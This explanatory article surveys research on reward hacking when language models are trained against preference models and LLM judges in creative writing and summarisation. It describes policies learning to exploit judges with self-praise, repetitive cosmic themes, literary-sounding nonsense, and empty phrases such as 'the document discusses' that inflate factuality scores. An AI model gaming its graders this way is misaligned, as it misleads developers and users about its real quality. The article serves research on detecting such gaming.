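# Detecting metric gaming in subjective tasks that have no ground truth

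## What is metric gaming when no answer can be checked?

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving the thing the score stands for. It is older than computing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. In machine learning the usual name is reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, over-optimisation and specification gaming among its near-synonyms. The problem matters for language models because developers train them partly by trial and error against a score. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes something, and a grader scores it. Training then makes high-scoring writing more likely, whether or not the writing is better.

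How easy metric gaming is to catch depends on the task. If a model is asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a short program can compare its reply with 5,050. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers of this kind, which run unit tests on code or compare a maths answer with a stored solution. Models game these checkers too, but researchers can at least count the cases. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a variant with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time.

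A short story or poem has no stored solution to compare it with. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets two short poems side by side and asks the reader which is better and how anyone would tell. The grade has to come from a person's or a model's judgment, and a policy can learn the quirks of that judgment as readily as it learns to write well.

### How a poem gets a number

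In the oldest method, human labellers read two answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a five- or eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. As Lambert points out, that answer only has to be better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

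Labels on old pairs cannot grade a new answer, so developers use them to train a preference model: a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers, a and b, into a probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

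If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the model gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice, which is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen story higher by 1 and 1.31 if it scored that story lower by 1.

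Only the difference between two preference-model scores matters. If both scores rose by 100, A would still win 73% of the time. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum of 10, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

A single number may also fail to capture what people like about a text. A reader who admired the plot but disliked the dialogue has to combine both reactions into one choice. Lambert notes that preferences drift, possibly even over a long labelling session, and that the visual layout of the options affects which one people pick.

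A cheaper method replaces the labeller with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. It can write out its reasons before giving a mark. According to Lambert, models became good enough for this around the GPT-4 generation. Wang and colleagues stress in their survey that the developer gets one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. A training judge is a judge whose scores are used to train the policy.

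Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, that the judge marks as met or not met. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) separates hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, from principles, which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning or a coherent style. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One hard rule requires exactly five artifacts, which the judge can check by counting, but one principle requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which is still a subjective judgment. The rubric also lists "a sense of intrigue and mystery" as a hard rule, though that is subjective too. Rubrics make grading more orderly, but the judge still has to make subjective judgments, and adding up the marks creates failures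 of its own.

### Training against the number

Reinforcement learning turns the score into a change in the policy. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and which other researchers now apply to open-ended writing. It works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The DeepSeekMath team used 64.
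2. The judge or preference model scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. Training makes the word choices in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.
5. The cycle starts again with new prompts.

Another term penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

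If four stories score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training pushes the policy towards the story that scored 7 and away from the one that scored 5.

Because of the division in step 3, a quirk worth a tenth of a point can steer the training when nothing else separates the answers. Suppose four stories are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 6.0 and the fourth 6.1 because it closes with a line praising its own craft. The average is 6.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the self-praising story comes out at +1.73, a harder push than the 7 received in the first group.

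### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the training judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the judge adds to the score for features that do not make the answer better, such as length, flattery, self-praise or a layout the judge prefers. Noise is random variation in the score, which averages out over many answers. Gaming occurs when average bias rises during training while average true quality stalls or falls.

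In a made-up example with the noise averaged out, a judge scores a policy's stories at 6.5 before training and 7.8 after.

| | Before training | After, if the policy gamed the judge | After, if the stories improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Judge's score | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The training log contains only the bottom row. A developer sees 6.5 become 7.8 in both cases and can't work out the rows above from those two figures. Every method of detecting gaming in subjective tasks therefore needs information from outside that row, whether from another judge, a person, or a feature of the text itself.

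Some cases fall between gaming and real improvement. If quality rises from 6.0 to 6.2 and bias from 0.5 to 1.6, the total is again 7.8. By the definition, this strictly isn't gaming, because quality rose, but 1.1 of the 1.3 points gained are bias. A developer who reports the full 1.3 as progress is mistaken about most of it, so "partial gaming" seems a fair description.

A grader can answer two separate questions instead of giving a single total. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) takes this approach for tasks whose prompt states an exploitable metric, such as word count or readability. An LLM judge marks whether the answer exploits the metric in a way the requester would clearly not want. It then rates from 1 to 5 how well the answer serves the actual request, ignoring the metric. Separate marks are sensible because an answer can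 exploit the metric and still be passable, or be poor without exploiting it. But both marks come from another language model, and the exploitable metric is already known in these tasks. In ordinary training, nobody has a list of the features that the judge over-rewards.

### What "true quality" could mean

So far true quality has been a row in a table. For a short story it is much less clear what the row contains.

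Quality might mean expert consensus, so that the story is as good as experienced editors, reading independently, agree it is. A developer can measure that, though hiring editors costs money. But editors disagree about good stories too, and averaging their marks may favour a story that none of them strongly dislikes over one that half of them love.

It might instead be the reader's considered preference, the choice they would make after finishing both stories and thinking them over. A policy can exploit the difference between that choice and the quick click that trains a preference model. For example, an opening line that impresses a hurried labeller may seem shallow on a second reading.

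For advice and summaries, later usefulness is the more natural standard. It depends on whether the person who followed the advice ended up better off, or whether the summary misled anyone who relied on it. But these outcomes take time to appear and depend partly on luck, and the standard hardly makes sense for a poem.

The same policy can count as improved under one of these standards and as gaming under another. Someone with a weak business plan may prefer an encouraging reply today but a blunt one after a night's sleep. If training makes the policy more encouraging, that is an improvement when judged by immediate preference and gaming when judged by considered preference. Anyone who alleges gaming therefore has to say which standard they mean.

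Gaming can be defined even when quality is not, because claims about particular changes are often easier to defend than claims about overall quality. Readers don't need a theory of literature to judge that a story gains nothing from a closing paragraph about how moving it is. A sceptic could still doubt that there is any overall quality to measure, and Lambert reports that some behavioural economists regard preferences as a measuring device more than as a fact about people.

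### What gaming is not

A change of style is not gaming if readers want the new style. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better: one plain sentence of tips, and a structured plan with headings, lists and a rule of thumb. Preference training moves models from the first style towards the second. Some of that change helps people who skim. It becomes gaming when more headings still raise the score but no longer help the reader, and counting headings does not show when that happens.

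A judge with a constant bias is also harmless in this respect. If a judge adds 1.5 points to every answer, the extra cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and again when GRPO subtracts the group average. The score is too high throughout, but the bias doesn't make it rise. If the judge instead adds 1.5 points only to answers with some feature, such as a confident tone, the policy can produce more and more such answers, so the average bias grows even though the judge's rule stays fixed. Distinguishing a constant bias from a growing one requires comparing judges.

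A model can also appear to game a metric when readers' tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer lush prose. A preference model trained on their choices will score spare prose about 0.41 higher, the gap that corresponds to 60% in the formula. A policy that only maximises this score will always write spare prose. The readers who prefer lush prose are worse off, and may well complain that the model has learned to please the judge, but the score still reflects what most readers wanted. If there is a fault, it is in the decision to use a single score for readers with different tastes.

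### The formal definitions

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Take a proxy score and a true reward, and let J₁ and J₂ be the average amounts of each that a policy earns. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

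Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 point for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true values are 1 and 2.

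The main theorem covers cases where the possible policies include all those that choose their actions by probability, as language models do. In these cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. For example, suppose three stories have true qualities of 0, 5 and 10, and a judge scores them 0, 6 and 10. A policy that always writes the middle story averages 5 in true quality and 6 in the judge's score. A policy that writes the best story 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 5.5 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first would raise the judge's score but lower true quality, so the judge is hackable even though it ranks the three stories correctly.

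Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce anything close to either one, and a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The deeper problem for subjective tasks is that the definition assumes a true reward that assigns a value to every policy, and so ranks any two policies. If readers are split between spare and lush prose, or if there is no agreement on whether the standard is considered preference or later usefulness, there may be no such ranking for the proxy to violate.

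Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It also suits practice better, because the model before training is a natural base policy and the only question is whether the new stories are worse than the old ones. The made-up policy above, which fell from 6.0 to 5.8, counts as hacking. But a policy that rises from 6.0 to 6.8 and then falls to 6.2 does not, although the last part of its training made it worse. The definition in terms of rising bias can catch that decline, so it is probably the more useful of the two for detection during training.

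### Experiments in which the true score is known

Nobody can measure the true quality of a story directly, so researchers have built artificial settings in which they define it. In the classic example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, to stand in for humans and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of these for validation and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

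The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Training past that peak is called over-optimisation.

The team measured progress by a distance, d: the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from their starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − β log d)

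and for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. In the second formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 4, and goes negative after that. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

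Larger proxy models and more comparison data both delayed the fall, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising d gave no benefit beyond that of stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation moving the policy towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping.

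The experiment could not include a mismatch between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Human labels can be wrong, and Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation. They recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A second camera would have exposed the hand, but no comparable check exists for a story that only looks profound. Gaming that fools the rater in this way matters most in subjective work.

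CHERRL, a recent counterpart built for studying gaming, uses LLM judges and rubrics. Wang and colleagues take an ordinary judge's score as the clean reference and add a bonus of 0.5 whenever another judge detects a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. This bonus is the bias term, so its value is known. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and on a medical one. Six of the eight runs produced gaming, in which the total score rose while the clean score levelled off or fell. The self-praise run on medical questions did the most visible harm. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics from domain experts, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

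The clean score still comes from an LLM judge, so CHERRL isolates one known bias but does not measure the judge's own biases. The two runs without gaming were those that rewarded blessing phrases in the instruction-following task and a set format in the medical task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus. That fits how GRPO works, because the bonus cannot lift any answer above its group's average if no answer in the group receives it.

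## What does gaming look like in creative writing?

A judge of stories has unintended biases, unlike the judge in the CHERRL experiments, whose bias the researchers chose. How much gaming these biases allow depends partly on how closely the judge's preferences match readers' taste.

### How often judges agree with readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with short stories and readers upvote the ones they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt, one with more upvotes than the other. They kept 2,480 pairs from 2023 or later for testing and used 43,827 older pairs for training.

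Raw vote counts make poor labels because earlier replies have more time to collect votes, and a lead of one or two votes may be luck. The team dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, required a gap of at least 25% between the two stories in a pair, and accepted a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. In a side experiment without this last step, the preference model levelled off at 70% agreement with readers and usually picked the longer story, so a policy could have raised its score by writing more.

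Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf LLM judge in the test, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A preference model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the LitBench pairs, reached 78%. The off-the-shelf judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

The preference model agrees with readers on 78% of the 2,480 test pairs, so it disagrees on about 550. Some of those disagreements probably come from flaws in the votes. Fein and colleagues note that humour, timing and an author's reputation all affect upvotes, so even a perfect judge of stories would score below 100%, and nobody knows by how much. The agreement rate also doesn't separate a judge's bias, which a policy can learn to exploit, from its noise, which a policy can't.

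Agreement also depends on who wrote the stories. People wrote all the stories in the LitBench pairs. Fein and colleagues tried the same preference model on five writing tests from other researchers, which compare edited drafts and consist largely of AI-written text.

| Test | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
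| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

On four of the five, the model did slightly better or slightly worse than chance. That is worrying because the preference model scores only AI-written stories during training.

As a more direct check, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to choose between the stories that the preference model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, and Fein and colleagues treat it as evidence for the model. But each pair came from the two extremes of 64 stories, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a 56.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.26. The workers may have disagreed so much among themselves that no judge could have done much better, and expert readers might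 have separated the stories more sharply. Even so, a policy could apparently raise its score a lot here while most readers noticed little difference.

### A training run on readers' votes

Given these numbers, training a model against the LitBench preference model looks risky. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on LitBench's prompts, with the preference model as the only source of reward. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 stories per prompt, and used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

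As an outside check, the team tested saved checkpoints on EQ-Bench Creative Writing. Each checkpoint wrote 96 stories, and an LLM judge scored every story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. The final result is an average on a scale from 0 to 100.

The preference model's score kept climbing, while the EQ-Bench score rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by step 200. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with an artificial gold model, but this experiment used short stories and a preference model built from real readers' votes. The 58.9 is the best of many checkpoints, so luck probably inflates it a little. But the average over steps 150 to 200 was still 2.9 points lower, at 56.0.

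Baldo and colleagues also ran a second version, in which another language model kept adding penalties for bad habits it found in the stories. Late in training, the policy trained with these penalties had a lower preference score than the first (10.93 against 12.19), but it finished with a higher EQ-Bench score (60.5 against 54.8).

EQ-Bench scores also come from a language model, which weakens this evidence. The judge here was GLM 5.2, so the falling curve means that GLM 5.2 gave the stories lower scores while the preference model gave them higher ones. GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties used in the second run, and it may favour stories that avoid what it had penalised. For a counselling task in the same paper, two other judges graded the same conversations and showed the same pattern, but the paper reports only GLM 5.2's scores for the stories. This casts some doubt on the comparison between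 the two runs, but less on the decline within the first, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that run's training.

Other evidence from the first run can be checked with a word search, without a judge. Baldo and colleagues gave the policy 971 held-out prompts from LitBench's test set, and by the end of training almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". The policy had settled on one theme regardless of the prompt. It is unclear from this run whether the preference model rewards the word itself or the cosmic scale that tends to accompany it.

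The reasoning that the policy writes before each story also changed, although the preference model never scores it. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% at the end. The preference model was trained on that forum's votes, so the increase is consistent with a policy that writes for those voters more than for the prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, because a human writer can also think about the audience without cheating.

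The run with penalties produced something like a field guide to the policy's habits. Every five steps GLM 5.2 read a sample of stories, looked for faults in those that had scored above their group's average, and wrote a description of what it found. Its list of 15 for creative writing includes these:

- Characters trade lines that sound deep but contradict each other, such as "I want to die" and "You are dead".
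- The stakes swell far beyond the prompt. In one story a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent.
- A villain or sceptic hears one short speech and gives in, often in tears.
- A guilt-ridden hero learns from a late arrival that the terrible deed secretly saved many lives.
- The story reaches its natural end and then continues through several epilogues that repeat the theme.

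GLM 5.2 was instructed to look for reward hacking, and a model told to find faults will probably find some. The list therefore identifies habits that the preference model may reward, but it doesn't prove that the model rewards each one.

Two of the suspected patterns could plausibly come from LitBench. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of its story pairs closely, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist. Readers do like twists, but the hero's secret innocence seems to take that preference well past the point where it helps a story.

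GLM 5.2 also flagged stories for their length, with some running past 2,000 and even 2,500 words. Fein and colleagues had carefully balanced long and short winners, so their preference model should have had little bias towards length. But LitBench excluded any story longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or very roughly 1,500 words of English. The preference model was therefore scoring stories longer than any it had learned from, the kind of mismatch that Gao and colleagues blamed for their own falling curves.

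### Nonsense that scores well

The empty but deep-sounding dialogue was the first habit GLM 5.2 described, only 10 steps into training. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, has studied a similar weakness in judges, without training any policy.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP news report, outlines the experiments. Heilig began with three flat sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and he sees a surveillance camera. He then altered them repeatedly, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, until hardly any meaning remained. One of the most extreme versions included an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". He asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality and repeated the tests many times.

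Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher than the starting sentences. AFP doesn't give individual scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The starting sentences are also dull, so a judge may be right to prefer a slightly decorated version. The extreme versions are stronger evidence because GPT still rated them highly, even though they contain almost nothing for a reader to understand.

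Turning on the models' reasoning did not remove the effect. This is less surprising given LitBench, in which Fein and colleagues found that one kind of trained judge agreed with readers 78% of the time when it answered directly and 72% when it first wrote out its reasons. They also found that judges were right more often when their written reasons discussed the plot. Heilig's extreme versions barely have a plot, which may partly explain why the effect persisted.

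Researchers had noticed something similar in older models. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) reports that models rated sentences too highly on a scale from 1, "not at all profound", to 5, "very profound". Some of the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity."

People may also fall for this nonsense. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's work, told AFP that he was not sure humans are so very different from LLMs. If they aren't, replacing the LLM judge with a hurried human labeller might not solve the problem. The nonsense still fails by the standard of considered preference, though, once a reader stops to ask what it means.

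Heilig changed both wording and meaning, so his experiments don't show how much a judge would reward style when the content stays the same. *AI is Misled by GenAI* comes closer to showing this, although it studies brainstorming rather than stories. It gave seven language models a version of a standard creativity test, in which they had to think up unusual uses for ordinary objects. It then reworded the answers more concisely, keeping the core ideas, and scored both versions with four automatic measures of originality.

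In their original wording, the models' answers scored a median of 1.46 standard deviations higher for originality than those of 30 human participants. The rewording removed nearly half of this apparent advantage, leaving a lead of 0.80. The remaining lead could be real originality or bias that the rewording didn't remove.

#### From the judge to GPT-5's own prose

Heilig's experiments show that certain GPT models, acting as judges, reward literary-sounding nonsense. Critics of GPT-5's fiction go further and conclude that OpenAI trained the model against judges that reward such writing, and that this caused its strained, image-heavy prose. Heilig told AFP that such effects could pass from one version of a model to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work.

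The mechanism is plausible. In an experiment where Baldo and colleagues controlled the reward, a policy's stories took on the features that a preference model favored. For GPT-5, however, the argument depends on what graded its stories during training, which Heilig's tests can't show. GPT-5 may instead have picked up a tendency to favor ornate prose from the texts it was trained on, which could affect both its writing and its judging without any judge having rewarded it. Two training runs that differed only in the judge could separate these explanations, but only OpenAI could run them on GPT-5.

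AFP's report includes no response from OpenAI, but Heilig suspects that the company noticed his work. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone had modified the model to recognise them. If so, the change was narrow, because his later tests still found the effect in GPT-5.4. In that case, published phrases may stop working as a test even though the model's underlying taste remains.

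### When a harmless device becomes evidence

Hardly any of the devices in these cases is a fault by itself. "Galactic" is a good word for a space opera, a twist can be what makes a story good, and some fine poems make almost no sense on a first reading. Baldo and colleagues make a similar point about the counselling replies in their other experiment, where one reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless but a policy that opens most of its replies that way has a problem.

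A preference model can't detect this repetition because it scores each story separately. A reader who found a galactic empire in every story on the forum would soon tire of it, but the model scores the nine-hundredth as if it were the first.

The group comparison in GRPO makes gaming worse. Suppose a cosmic ending adds 0.5 to a story's score and the 16 stories for a prompt are otherwise equally good. If 4 of the 16 have such an ending, the group's average rises by 0.125. Those four stories are then 0.375 above the average and the other twelve are 0.125 below it, so training favours cosmic endings. Once 15 of the 16 have one, they are only 0.03 above the average, while the remaining story is 0.47 below it. Training then barely reinforces the cosmic endings but strongly discourages the one story without one, and nothing in the reward counteracts this.

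Repetition across unrelated prompts is better evidence of gaming than anything in a single story, because a device chosen to suit the story would vary with the prompt. The repetition still has to be compared with the policy's output before training, since human authors and models that have never trained against a judge also have pet words. In the run by Baldo and colleagues, the share of reasoning traces that named the forum rose from 1% at the start to 59% at the end, so the habit developed almost entirely during training.

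## What does gaming look like in summaries and reviews?

A summary is easier to check than a story because a reader can compare each statement with the source text, but deciding whether the summary mentions the right things still takes judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an example from Reddit, in which a woman planning her wedding felt anxious about shopping for dresses without her mother. According to one summary, she had doubts about trying on dresses, but she never wrote that. Another mentioned only that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers preferred the inaccurate summary and three preferred the accurate one.

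A policy can game a summary's score by including false statements that the judge misses, or by including only true statements but choosing the ones that score well over the ones a reader needs.

### Counting shared words

For years researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on Monday". ROUGE-1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's eight words that appear in the summary.

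| Summary | Its words found in the reference | Reference words it contains | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved a bridge | 4 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 0.62 |
| the council rejected the new bridge on Monday | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Monday the new council on the approved bridge | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

The only true and readable summary comes last. A variant called ROUGE-L counts only words that appear in the same order as in the reference. This lowers the scrambled summary's score to 0.50, but the false one still scores 0.88.

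In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first model learned by imitating human-written summaries. Starting from that model, the team trained a second with ROUGE-L as its reward and a third with a mixture of imitation and ROUGE-L. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote each one.

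| Training | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone got the highest score but wrote the worst summaries. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. This model's summary of it scored 50, against 41.6 for the imitation model's, and ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Two earlier fragments seem to credit Button with finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, although the article says Hamilton did. The names and verbs still raise the ROUGE score because they match the reference, even when the summary credits the wrong driver.

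Paulus and colleagues also tried rewarding ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The mixed reward avoided these problems, probably because imitation kept the sentences close to normal English.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with a preference model. Labellers compared 64,832 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, and the team trained preference models on those choices, then trained policies against those models. This worked well at first. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

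Some of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. A statistical adjustment for length lowered the preference for the trained policies by about 5 percentage points, but a policy with 6.7 billion parameters still beat the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

To test how far this training could go, the team used an earlier preference model to train a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less, while the preference model predicted that they would like them more. By the end, the preference model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. Gao and colleagues later found a similar curve using an artificial gold model, but people made the final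 judgments in the earlier experiment, so its decline can't be a quirk of a second model.

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from their most heavily trained policy, on subjects from gymnastics to self-harm scars. One, of a complaint about a broken fridge, says the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends with "pls halp". All eight contain "pls", three question marks in a row and the phrase "negatively effecting". Six mention an attempted compromise, which none of the human-written summaries of the same posts mention. The policy's summaries still convey the rough gist, as the team notes, so they would pass a check on the main topic alone.

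This policy had moved much further from its starting point than developers would normally allow. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the team's two main policies. Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of this divergence, which gives about 16 for this policy and roughly 4 for the other two. The garbled summaries show what heavy optimization eventually produces, but gaming would be much harder to see at an ordinary stopping point.

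The summaries may plead for help because the preference model rewards it. The team took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A preference model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the garbled summaries, scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. A larger model did so about 26% of the time. Researchers can run this kind of test without a training run, by adding something useless and checking whether the score goes up.

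Another test showed that the larger preference model was biased towards longer summaries. People edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model did so only 62.6% of the time. The model was still good at detecting some serious errors. It chose the correct original over a version with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time.

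### Raising a factuality score with empty phrases

Word overlap and general preference scores are not designed to check whether a summary is true to its source, so researchers built separate factuality measures. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six of them in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* Five used smaller specialised models, and the sixth used an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge.

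They looked for weaknesses by finding word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. Two of these pairs were "the document" and "document discusses", so they added the fragment "the document discusses" to the end of other summaries. They also tried adding a full sentence stating that the summary's information was in the document, which, like the fragment, contains no facts about the subject.

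On most of the specialised measures, these additions raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error. In one handpicked example, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the claim was followed by the fragment. On four of the measures, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries.

Copying text from the source can also raise a summary's score without fixing its errors. When Ramprasad and Wallace added a random source sentence to a summary that contained an error, the score rose on most measures, often by as much as if they had corrected the error. A policy rewarded by such a measure could mask its errors by adding copied sentences.

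The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't prove that a policy would find these tricks, but a policy probably would. The fragment came from words that summaries already use, so some of a policy's answers would contain it by chance, and GRPO could then reinforce it.

Adding the empty phrases barely changed the LLM judge's scores, but the judge sometimes favored real-world facts over what the document said. The researchers altered documents to contradict well-known facts, then gave the judge each document with two summaries, one that matched the altered document and one that was true in the real world but unsupported by it. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. The effect is small, but it could matter for summaries of fiction, disputed claims or recent news.

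### What newer summarisers learn

Recent training methods use language models to score summaries, and the failures are often subtler than obvious nonsense like "pls halp". *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to summarize information about a user from several sources. One reward was the probability that a prediction model assigned to the correct answer about the user when given the summary. The resulting summaries focused on the user's activities and included little from the other sources, because the activities increased the prediction model's confidence the most.

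Every statement in such a summary could be accurate, so a factuality check might find nothing wrong. The reward on validation data also improved during training. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the summaries.

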